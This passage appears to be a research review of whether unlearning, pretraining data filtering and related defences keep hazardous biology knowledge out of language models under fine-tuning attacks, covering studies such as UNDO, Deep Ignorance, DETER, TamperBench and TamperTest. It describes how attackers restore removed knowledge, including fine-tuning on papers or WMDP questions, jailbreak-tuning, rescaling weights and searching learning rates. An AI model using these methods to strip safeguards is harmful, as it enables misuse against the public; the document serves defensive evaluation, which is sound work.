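Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, abandon the old weights. Their first experiment is perhaps the clearest demonstration that a model's outputs don't reveal what it has kept. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. No unlearning method that works on outputs could do better. Yet when they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

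A third model started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This kind of imitation, called distillation, seems to transfer the teacher model's behavior but not its hidden knowledge.

A real developer has no perfectly ignorant teacher, so Lee and colleagues next used an unlearned model as the teacher. The fresh students were much slower to relearn than the unlearned models themselves, and in some cases nearly as slow as models trained on filtered data. Results were weaker when the teacher had unlearned badly. To save computing, the researchers then tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of from random weights:

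θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise and β sets its size. At α = 0 the student keeps all the old weights, and at α = 1 it keeps none. Larger values of α gave more resistance but needed more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the method, called UNDO, matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computing, and only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels.

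The results for hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. This made WMDP knowledge harder to recover but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they trained the student on too little text, equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. Nobody has shown that the stronger results carry over to a large model. A developer who plans to distil a large model into a smaller one could try UNDO with little extra compute by unlearning first.

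### Refusal and ignorance

If a model still refuses after an attack, changing its behaviour takes more effort than that attack used, but the knowledge may still be there. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removing knowledge if it is hard enough to reach. But an attack that needs only ten harmless examples or 16 training steps would deter very few people. Hidden knowledge is also more dangerous than knowledge attackers would have to supply, because they can recover it without ever having had it themselves. Even removal doesn't guarantee slow relearning, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove with a one-weight example, so a developer has to measure how much effort recovery takes in either case.

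Lacking knowledge also doesn't make a model refuse to answer. The classifier that had never seen the unusual aeroplanes still labelled every one of them, and the model that had never learned the birthdays still chose a date. Hu, Fu and colleagues give an example in which the original Zephyr-7B declined to give full instructions, while the unlearned version tried to answer and produced garbled text. A developer who wants a model to refuse questions about the removed knowledge has to train the refusals separately.

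## Experiments on models that never saw the hazardous material

If a developer leaves hazardous text out of the pretraining data, the weights should contain little hazardous knowledge for retraining on harmless data to uncover. Testing this is expensive because each version of a filter requires training a new model from scratch, so most of the experiments use small models.

### What the filter took out

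For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. Half of the last 50 billion came from other sources, mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions with answers. The team used more science than usual in this last phase because a filter can only make a measurable difference if the unfiltered model learns some biology.

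The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model picked out of about 15,000 papers that Li and colleagues had collected as examples of unwanted biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. The rest go to a classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, which decides whether to keep them. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

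The strong version of the filter discards every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the last. The weak version is the same in the first phase but uses the classifier in the last, where it removed 4.96%. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

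The table compares the models before any attack. Both biology columns come from the corrected versions of WMDP-Bio, on which guessing scores 25%. The last column averages scores on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Model | Biology, options shown together | Biology, options scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
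| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Neither filter noticeably harmed general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering improved the model. On biology questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing when they couldn't compare the answer options, and somewhat better when they could.

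A filtered model might also score badly because the filter had removed too many multiple-choice questions from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 100,000 documents of multiple-choice questions with the unwanted biology removed. Both gained about two percentage points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

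However, the filter had little knowledge to keep out. With the options scored separately, the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 21 points above chance. The experiment can't show whether the same filter would work as well on a model that learns more from each document.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

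O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them on the papers that the filter was meant to exclude. They ran the attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. Each run went through all 24,453 papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest earlier attack in their review of comparable studies ran for 3,000 steps, with one example per step.

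For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method, which Che and colleagues tested under the name representation rerouting, trains a model to scramble its activations on unwanted text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with circuit breaking.

Training on harmless text produced an even clearer contrast. When the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering keeps the model from learning it.

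An attack on the activations was the exception, raising the filtered models' scores considerably when the answer options appeared together but not when the team scored each option separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models to exploit cues in the options. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts containing worked examples.

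The attack ended at 10,000 steps, so a developer can't tell from this result how much training would defeat the filter completely. O'Brien and colleagues also say that 10,000 steps isn't a large amount in absolute terms. Someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand.

O'Brien and colleagues think suitable training text may be harder to get outside their experiment, where the attacker had a ready-made collection that experts had assembled for research. Someone who wanted truly hazardous knowledge would have to gather the documents without that help, and a novice might not know which ones to trust. This is a plausible reason to expect filtering to deter some people, but nobody in the study tried to assemble such a collection, and the researchers acknowledge that the link between the effort spent on a dataset and the damage it does is poorly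 understood.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter's effect by adding false information about the unwanted biology to the last phase of training. This made the models slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, as measured by one of the two biology tests. On other measures it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology made them better at guessing.

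### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model can use information in its prompt that was missing from its training data. For example, a model trained without any text on beehives could probably answer a question about swarming if the user pasted in the relevant page of a beekeeping manual.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use biology information supplied in the prompt. They asked 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, roughly matching the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking disrupts the processing of biology text wherever the text comes from, so models with both filtering and circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. But when the team fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combinations.

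How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search for a document can also read it, so the model provides little extra help. That seems right for their questions, which they designed to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. The argument is less convincing for a capable model, which could explain a difficult paper to a novice, compare it with ten others, or point out a missing step. Many AI systems also search the web themselves, so the user may not need to know what to look for.

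An attacker must have the text to put it in a prompt or fine-tune a model on it. Filtering therefore protects most against misuse that depends on material few people can find, and least where the material is public but hard to understand.

### A retest with rescaled weights

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues published a new attack on two of these models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. In their introduction, they describe the original results as "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model" and suggest that filtering may do little or nothing for tamper resistance. The parameterization is the arrangement of the weights, and the researchers changed it by rescaling the attention weights, as they had in BERT-Tiny. The rescaling takes one pass through those weights and requires no training or data.

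They then fine-tuned the models on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions, in 293 updates of four questions each. They held out another 100 questions to test whether the models had learned anything more general. They repeated each attack three times with the questions in a different order.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
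| Unfiltered, original scale | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, original scale | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

At their original scales, the unfiltered model learned faster and ended up well ahead of the filtered one. Rescaling the filtered model let it match the unfiltered model on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had seen all the biology text.

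Rescaling had a smaller effect on the held-out scores, where it reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from 14.7 points to 6.0, or by about 60%. These scores are better evidence than the training scores, because a model can memorise the answers to questions it has trained on, but they are imprecise. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 54% has a standard error of about five points, so the remaining difference could be noise.

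The comparison is also uneven. An attacker would look for the scale at which each model learns fastest, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tried the unfiltered model only at its original scale and at one chosen to slow it down. If the unfiltered model also learns faster at some other scale, the gap might reappear.

Their attack differs enough from the original that it is hard to say either result overturns the other. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers and tested on questions, so the model had to learn biology from the papers and apply it in a different format. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained on questions from the test itself. Such training can teach the cues that make many WMDP-Bio answers guessable, and some held-out questions may overlap with the training questions. Their attack was also far shorter than the original and used plain gradient descent, for which the effect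 of rescaling is easiest to work out. Nobody has reported what rescaling would do to the original 10,000-step attack.

One result in the retest is worrying for filtering, even without comparing the two models after the attack. O'Brien and colleagues had measured the unfiltered model at 53% on the full test before any tampering. The rescaled filtered model reached 54% on held-out questions after training on fewer than 1,200 questions. It had recovered by the common standard of matching the original unfiltered model. Some of that improvement may be skill at multiple choice, but it took very little training.

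Later in the paper, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training, which fits the evidence much better than the introduction does. The experiment gives a good reason to distrust a resistance figure measured at a single scale of the weights, but it doesn't show that filtering has no effect.

### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents must either keep or discard an otherwise harmless document that contains a few unwanted sentences. Models can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

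In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology, a neighbouring subject. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them.

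The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, filtering tokens harmed the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents. The largest model trained with placeholders in place of the filtered tokens scored close to chance on two medical exams. Its answers to ordinary health questions were often nonsense, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

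The study reports a 7,000-fold slowdown for the largest model trained with placeholders, meaning that it predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both figures grew with model size, so filtering kept knowledge out of larger models more effectively. They measure how little the model had learned by the end of pretraining, not how much an attacker would have to spend.

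The differences were smaller under attack. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers, using whichever learning rate was fastest, until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, while the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. The result for document filtering is much less encouraging than the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues found, although they compared it with circuit breaking and measured quiz scores.

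The classifier also has to be accurate. When Rathi and Radford deliberately changed some of its labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this also makes the model worse at everything else.

### Giving hazardous knowledge a place to go

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes SGTM, a method meant to make labelling errors less harmful by training on the unwanted text and confining what the model learns from it to a small part of the network. Text labelled as unwanted can change only the weights in that part, while text labelled as harmless trains the rest of the network with that part switched off. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

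The method can work despite missed labels because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject tends to change the reserved weights anyway. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The final model was about as good at Spanish as one trained normally on less than 1% of that unlabelled text.

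Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology. An attacker needed 92 million biology tokens to restore the original performance. Reaching the same performance took 85 million tokens for models trained without the biology articles, or 92 million if the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For a model unlearned with RMU, it took 13 million. SGTM was about as resistant as filtering in this test, but it added roughly 5% to the computing needed for pretraining. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable when facts are supplied in the prompt.

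### Training against the subject during pretraining

Developers who filter a subject out of a model's training data can still use the discarded documents. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of them to push the model away from the subject while it learns everything else.

The researchers again used medicine as the stand-in for hazardous material. They filtered out the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of all tokens, and kept the most medical quarter of that text for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on this text to make the model worse at predicting it. An attacker then fine-tuned the finished model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many million tokens this fine-tuning took.

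| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone, with little effect on general text. The advantage grew quickly with size, but the last row isn't strictly comparable with the rest because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and heavier token filtering at the largest size.

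Even with the twentyfold increase, the model recovered after 2.09 million tokens, only 0.010% of what it had seen in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi note that none of the methods prevented recovery. But recovery on this measure didn't restore all of the model's abilities. On medical exam questions, the largest DETER model still scored lower than the filtered one at the end of an attack eight times as long.

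They also found that a model's lack of knowledge at release can be a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. A training program normally keeps running averages of past updates to smooth the next ones. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages in the smallest model, its error on medical text rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, so the suppression seemed far stronger. Yet the attacker needed almost exactly the same amount of fine-tuning, and sharing the averages also severely damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

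Glarou and Jaggi don't know why their method slows attackers down. The model might contain less medical knowledge, or suppression might have arranged the weights in a way that makes medicine hard to learn. The second possibility matters because the retest by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues suggests that an attacker may be able to rearrange the weights with little compute. Glarou and Jaggi let the attacker choose the learning rate but didn't test rearranging the weights.

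### Protein models

Some developers of models that work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language already filter their training data, leaving out viral data as a precaution. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models that learn to fill in missing parts of proteins. Researchers use these models for tasks such as predicting a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation, and many developers release them with open weights.

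Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on how well they predicted other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster. On one test of predicting mutations, increasing model size helped the filtered models 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and 99% as much on non-viral proteins.

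Further training on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability at every model size. Larger models needed more computing, but even the largest needed less than $80 worth. The attacker also had no difficulty finding data, because most of the relevant sequences are public. This field therefore lacks, at least for now, the scarcity of suitable text that O'Brien and colleagues hope will deter attackers.

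Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and checked the largest one at just four points during recovery, so the cost of attacking it is uncertain by a factor of almost two. They tried only full fine-tuning, and a cheaper attack may exist.

### Does a larger model cost more to attack?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to undo a filter. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more, and present this as a contradiction. Much of the disagreement may come from how much pretraining the models received. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, as developers usually do, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. If an attack needed the same number of tokens at every model size, its share of pretraining would fall as models grew in the first study and stay level in the second.

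Whether an attack takes more effort on larger models also depends on whether effort is measured in tokens or computing. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, document filtering took slightly fewer tokens to undo as the models grew, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. But training on each token takes about nine times as much computing in the largest model as in the smallest, so the attack used about seven times as much computing. Among the protein models, the attack took three to six times as much computing at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, while the computing per token rose about fourfold, so the attacker may have needed roughly the same number of tokens for both.

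The absolute numbers vary even more from study to study. Undoing a filter took about 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model and 85 million or more in the much smaller Wikipedia model. A single step of the attack on the Wikipedia model used 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice as many as the entire attack on Glarou and Jaggi's model. The subjects, training texts, batch sizes and recovery thresholds all differed, so a developer can't apply a figure from one of these studies to a new model. Comparing safeguards within a study is safer, and in those comparisons filtering consistently beats unlearning an unfiltered model, by a factor of 1.5 to more than ten.

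All of the models are small by current standards, and none of the studies tests real hazardous knowledge. Medicine, viral proteins and the biology in WMDP are convenient substitutes because researchers can measure them openly, but they are large subjects with a lot of text. A weapons-related subject might be narrower and easier to filter out, or it might overlap so much with ordinary science that the filter would miss most of it.

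The filters are also broader than many developers would accept. A company could hardly sell a general assistant that knew no medicine, and biologists would have little use for a protein model that failed on every virus. Maiwald and colleagues compared broader and narrower filters using models with 650 million parameters. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but increased the models' error on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much, so most of the benefit came from removing a small part of the data. However, a narrow filter mainly affected the virus families it removed, so a developer would have to know in advance which families mattered.

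### What filtering can hardly reach

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering is suited to precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. They don't expect it to prevent tendencies such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge. They attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models that another team had trained, one on ordinary data and one on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was considerably easier to steer into harmful behavior with examples in the prompt.

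The type of filter can also affect how well refusal training works. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, apparently because it could easily distinguish unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. The model trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

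General skills are harder still to filter out. A model learns to program, plan, explain and read technical papers from many kinds of text, and a developer can't remove that text without ruining the model. Skill at attacking computer systems is probably hard to filter out because much of it is ordinary programming ability applied to a harmful end. Rathi and Radford add that their classifier looks for text about a subject, while the text that most improves a capability may not mention the subject.

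Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. This closed 63% of the original gap between the filtered and unfiltered models in predicting mutations in viral proteins, and 33% on a separate set of tests. The filtered model regained part of the missing ability without training on any of the removed data, but it remained behind the unfiltered model, which also improved with the same training.

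A more capable model has more general skill to apply to a subject it was never taught. It may also learn more from the few documents that a filter misses, or from a page that someone pastes into the prompt. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could become more effective as models grow, then less effective beyond some size. If so, the turning point could easily lie above 6.9 billion parameters, the size of the largest model in these experiments.

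## Benchmarks and cost curves for tamper resistance

Two models that withstood the same number of fine-tuning steps may have withstood very different amounts of training, because one study's steps can be much larger than another's. Each step in O'Brien and colleagues' study covered about 33,000 tokens. Zloczower and colleagues trained on eight question-and-answer pairs at a time, each cut off at 512 tokens, so a step covered at most about 4,100. Five hundred steps would come to about 16 million tokens in the first study and at most about 2 million in the second. The number of steps an attack needs also depends on the learning rate and on the threshold for success, since a model may score 50% on a quiz long before it scores 60%.

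A run that stops after 500 steps without success sets a lower limit on the cost of that attack, but a different attack might cost less. A successful attack is more informative because it sets an upper limit on what an attacker has to spend. A developer who claims that tampering is expensive has to rely on failed attacks, so the strength of the claim depends on how hard the developer tried to make them succeed.

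### The same attack at five learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues ran one attack on nine versions of Llama with suppressed biology knowledge, on an undefended Llama, and on the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. They fully fine-tuned each model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions, six at a time, and tested it on 255 others. A run ended when the model got more than 60% of the test questions right, when it became much worse at predicting ordinary text, or after 510 steps (three passes through the questions). They used five learning rates and three random seeds for each. The table gives the average number of steps to 60% for some of the models, with learning rates in millionths.

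| Model | Score before attack | Rate 1 | Rate 5 | Rate 8 | Rate 10 | Rate 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | over 510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | over 510 | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29% | over 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 41% | not reported | not reported | not reported | over 510 | 126 |

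At the lowest learning rate, the defense lasted all 510 steps in seven of the nine defended Llama models. At ten times that rate, it failed in all nine within an average of 70 steps. A developer who had tested TAR only at the lowest rate could truthfully have said that it survived 510 steps of fine-tuning.

The two TAR results don't conflict, because the slow attack probably ended too early. The attack used AdamW, a common optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so ten steps at a rate of one millionth move the weights about as far as one step at ten millionths. For TAR, multiplying the steps by the learning rate gives 630, 608 and 660 at the three middle rates. Recovery at the lowest rate should therefore take 600 steps or more, but the runs stopped at 510.

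TAR lengthened the attack from 10 steps to 66, using the best learning rate for each model. Part of that difference comes from the undefended model's higher starting score, which left it only 12 percentage points to gain, compared with 31 for the TAR model. At six questions per step, 66 steps use only about 400 questions, which is a small obstacle even though the attack took over six times as many steps.

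The choice of optimiser can matter as much as the learning rate. After unlearning with the ELM method, a model regained the unlearned capability in 26 steps with AdamW at its best learning rate. With the Muon optimiser, it took 316 steps at the best of three learning rates and had not recovered after 765 steps at the other two.

### A filtered model that lasted 126 steps, or 10,000

The last row of the table seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who reported that their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues got the strongly filtered model to 60% in about 126 steps, less than one pass through the training questions.

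The long attack used scientific papers as its data, while the short attack used questions from the test itself, which are more direct preparation for that test.

The studies also measured success differently. O'Brien and colleagues used versions of WMDP-Bio that are harder to guess, and tested whether the filtered model had caught up with the unfiltered one. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues used the ordinary questions and a fixed threshold of 60%. The ordinary questions make the attack look more successful, but the threshold makes it look less successful because it required the filtered model to beat the unfiltered one, which had scored only 53% on the full test before any attack.

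Tuning probably explains less of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate of 20 millionths. In the shorter attack, a rate of 10 millionths took the model only to 48% after 510 steps, while 30 millionths succeeded. Their rate lies between these two, and their attack ran for far longer, so a slow learning rate is unlikely to be the main reason it failed. The data and the scoring seem to matter more, but nobody has separated their effects, for example by training on papers at several learning rates and scoring the result on both versions of the test.

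The shorter experiment also lacks a proper control for the filtered model. The undefended Llama had trained on far more text, so its ten steps are a poor baseline for measuring what the filter added. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues included the proper control, a matching unfiltered model, in their later retest.

The figure of 126 is how much training on similar questions the filtered model needed to pass a test, and 10,000 is how long it resisted one method of training on the literature. Neither figure measures what it would take to get dangerous help from the model.

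### Reading a cost curve

A plot of the whole attack avoids some of these problems. Zloczower and colleagues call the plots from their 72 attacks on defended models cost curves. The curves show harmfulness and general ability against the number of tokens the attacker has trained on, with measurements close together at the start and further apart later. If H(x) is the model's harmfulness after x tokens of fine-tuning and C(x) is its general ability, the cost of a successful attack is

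cost = smallest x for which H(x) ≥ h and C(x) ≥ c

where h and c are the levels the attacker needs. For a safeguard that removes knowledge, H can be the score on a quiz such as WMDP-Bio. A study that reports only one number has already chosen h and c for its readers. With the curves, readers can choose their own.

A curve can also suggest whether the researchers stopped too soon. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check from research on adversarial inputs, which is to double the length of the attack and see whether it becomes more successful. If it does, the shorter attack was too weak to support a claim of resistance.

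The two measures have to be reported together because either can mislead on its own. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues scored harmful answers with a small classifier that sometimes counts repetitive or garbled text as harmful, so a model broken by fine-tuning could look dangerous. They caught such cases by also tracking how well the model predicted ordinary text. General ability can also rise and fall during an attack, and the attacker can stop at the best point.

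Attacking an undefended model as a control shows how much of the attacker's work is due to the safeguard. In a separate test on harmful requests, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues needed 103 training steps to make most of a TAR model's answers harmful at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 96 for an undefended Llama model. At the highest learning rate, the TAR model took 46 steps and the undefended model took 40.

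The control model can also set the threshold that an attack must reach. In the DETER experiments, Glarou and Jaggi counted the fine-tuning tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's error on medical text. They used the learning rate and schedule that got each model there soonest, averaged three runs, and divided the result by the figure for document filtering. This is one of the better measures of attack cost in the field, but it still depends on what the researchers chose to measure. Their largest DETER model needed about nine times as many tokens as a model with token filtering, but by the end of a longer attack the two did about equally well on medical questions.

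Researchers also need to repeat the attack, and an average can hide the individual results. For a Llama model unlearned with gradient difference, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues report an average of 223 steps at a learning rate of five millionths, with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures fit two runs in which the model recovered after about 80 steps and one in which it hadn't recovered when the run stopped at 510. In that case, no run took close to 223 steps, and the true average is unknown because the third run was cut off.

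An attacker also has to find settings that work. In the comparison of learning rates, trying all five once would take about 844 steps for TAR and 173 for the undefended model. An attacker who already knew the best rate would need 66 and 10. The search adds many steps for both models, and TAR takes roughly five to seven times as many steps as the undefended model with or without it. A safeguard could still make the search longer if only a narrow range of settings defeated it, but that protection would last only until somebody published the settings. A study should therefore report both the compute used in the final run and the total including the search.

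The early points on a cost curve may overstate the cost of a short attack because the learning rate is still warming up. Running a separate attack for each length would solve this but multiply the work, which is already considerable. Zloczower and colleagues evaluated 2,016 checkpoints, including some from extra undefended models, on 1,000 harmful requests each, or about two million answers.

Tokens are a better unit for the horizontal axis than steps, but models divide text into tokens differently, and a token count doesn't reflect the size of the model, the attacker's labour or the price of the data.

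### TamperBench searches for the worst result

Safeguards are hard to compare when each team chooses its own attack, so Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to apply the same attacks and measurements to every model. Their main comparison covers nine kinds of attack and 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of them versions of Llama with published defences. For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, or 7,560 trials in total. The benchmark scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 according to how far the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are. It then keeps the most harmful result that stays within a limit on lost general ability. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

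Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90 under the most effective attack. Jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests written as jailbreak prompts, produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary full fine-tuning and LoRA averaged 0.82 and 0.81, so an attacker would lose little by using a standard method. In smaller tests, two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B, reached 0.88 and 0.93.

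A higher harmfulness score doesn't necessarily mean that a model was easier to attack, because the score combines whether the model answers with how good the answer is. After an attack, the instruction-tuned Llama models scored somewhat higher than their base models. Both refused about as often, so the difference seems to come from better answers. In the Qwen3 family, the base models scored higher.

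None of the published defences held up well. TAR had the largest effect, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. TamperBench measures lost ability against the defended model's score, so an attack on TAR could count as successful even if the attacked model scored only about 16% on MMLU-Pro. That model would be less useful to an attacker than the undefended Llama, which they could download instead.

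Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, with similar results. They then tested two of the defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. After they tuned Booster's settings against this attack, Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A paper that reported only this result would make Booster look like an excellent defence. Under a full-strength LoRA attack, however, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.

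TamperBench is good at disproving claims of strong resistance, but it doesn't measure cost. It records the worst result found by a search of fixed size, not the least training that would have been enough. A defence that made an attack ten times longer would get the same score as no defence if the search still beat it. Hossain and colleagues suggest the average over malicious attacks as a rough sign of how much searching an attacker might need, but a model could have a low average and still be broken quickly by one well-known method. Their experiments also covered only refusals, so the results are little evidence about filtering or unlearning.

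### TamperTest and the tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, follow each model through an attack and condense the curve into one number. They fine-tune the model for 500 steps and test it every 100. Safety, S(t), is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong after t steps. Capability, C(t), is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is

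TRI = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ S(t) × C(t) dt

where T is the length of the attack. (The published formula leaves out the division by T, but the reported scores are all below 1, so they must include it.) Multiplying the two measures at each moment keeps a model from earning a high score by being safe at one point in the attack and capable at another.

An invented example shows how the integral works. Suppose three models go through a 400-step attack, with tests every 100 steps. The table gives S × C at each test.

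| Model | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safeguard fails after step 200 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B: no safeguard, some knowledge | 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C: guesses on biology, weak elsewhere | 0.75 × 0.44 = 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

For model A, the averages over the four intervals are 0.42, 0.42, 0.30 and 0.18, and their mean is 0.33. Models B and C also score 0.33, although an attacker would find the three very different. After 300 steps, model A answers 70% of the biology questions correctly, while model B never exceeds 45%. Model C has no biology knowledge and little general knowledge. The score also depends on when the researchers stop the attack. If they continued to step 800 with no further change, model A's score would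 fall to 0.255 and the others would stay at 0.33.

The published rankings have the same problem. Of the eleven models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini ranked first, with a score of 0.358, although it has no defence against tampering. They suggest that its carefully selected training data may explain the result. Another possible explanation is that the model combines little biological knowledge with fairly good general ability, since the integral favours models that lacked the knowledge to begin with as well as those in which an attacker fails to restore it.

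TAR came last, with a score of 0.145. Its average safety during the attack was 0.917, so it got about 92% of the biology questions wrong. Random guessing would get only 75% wrong, which suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. Its average capability was 0.144, also worse than guessing on four-option questions. The low score is fair, but it reflects a model that had mostly stopped working rather than one whose knowledge was easy to recover.

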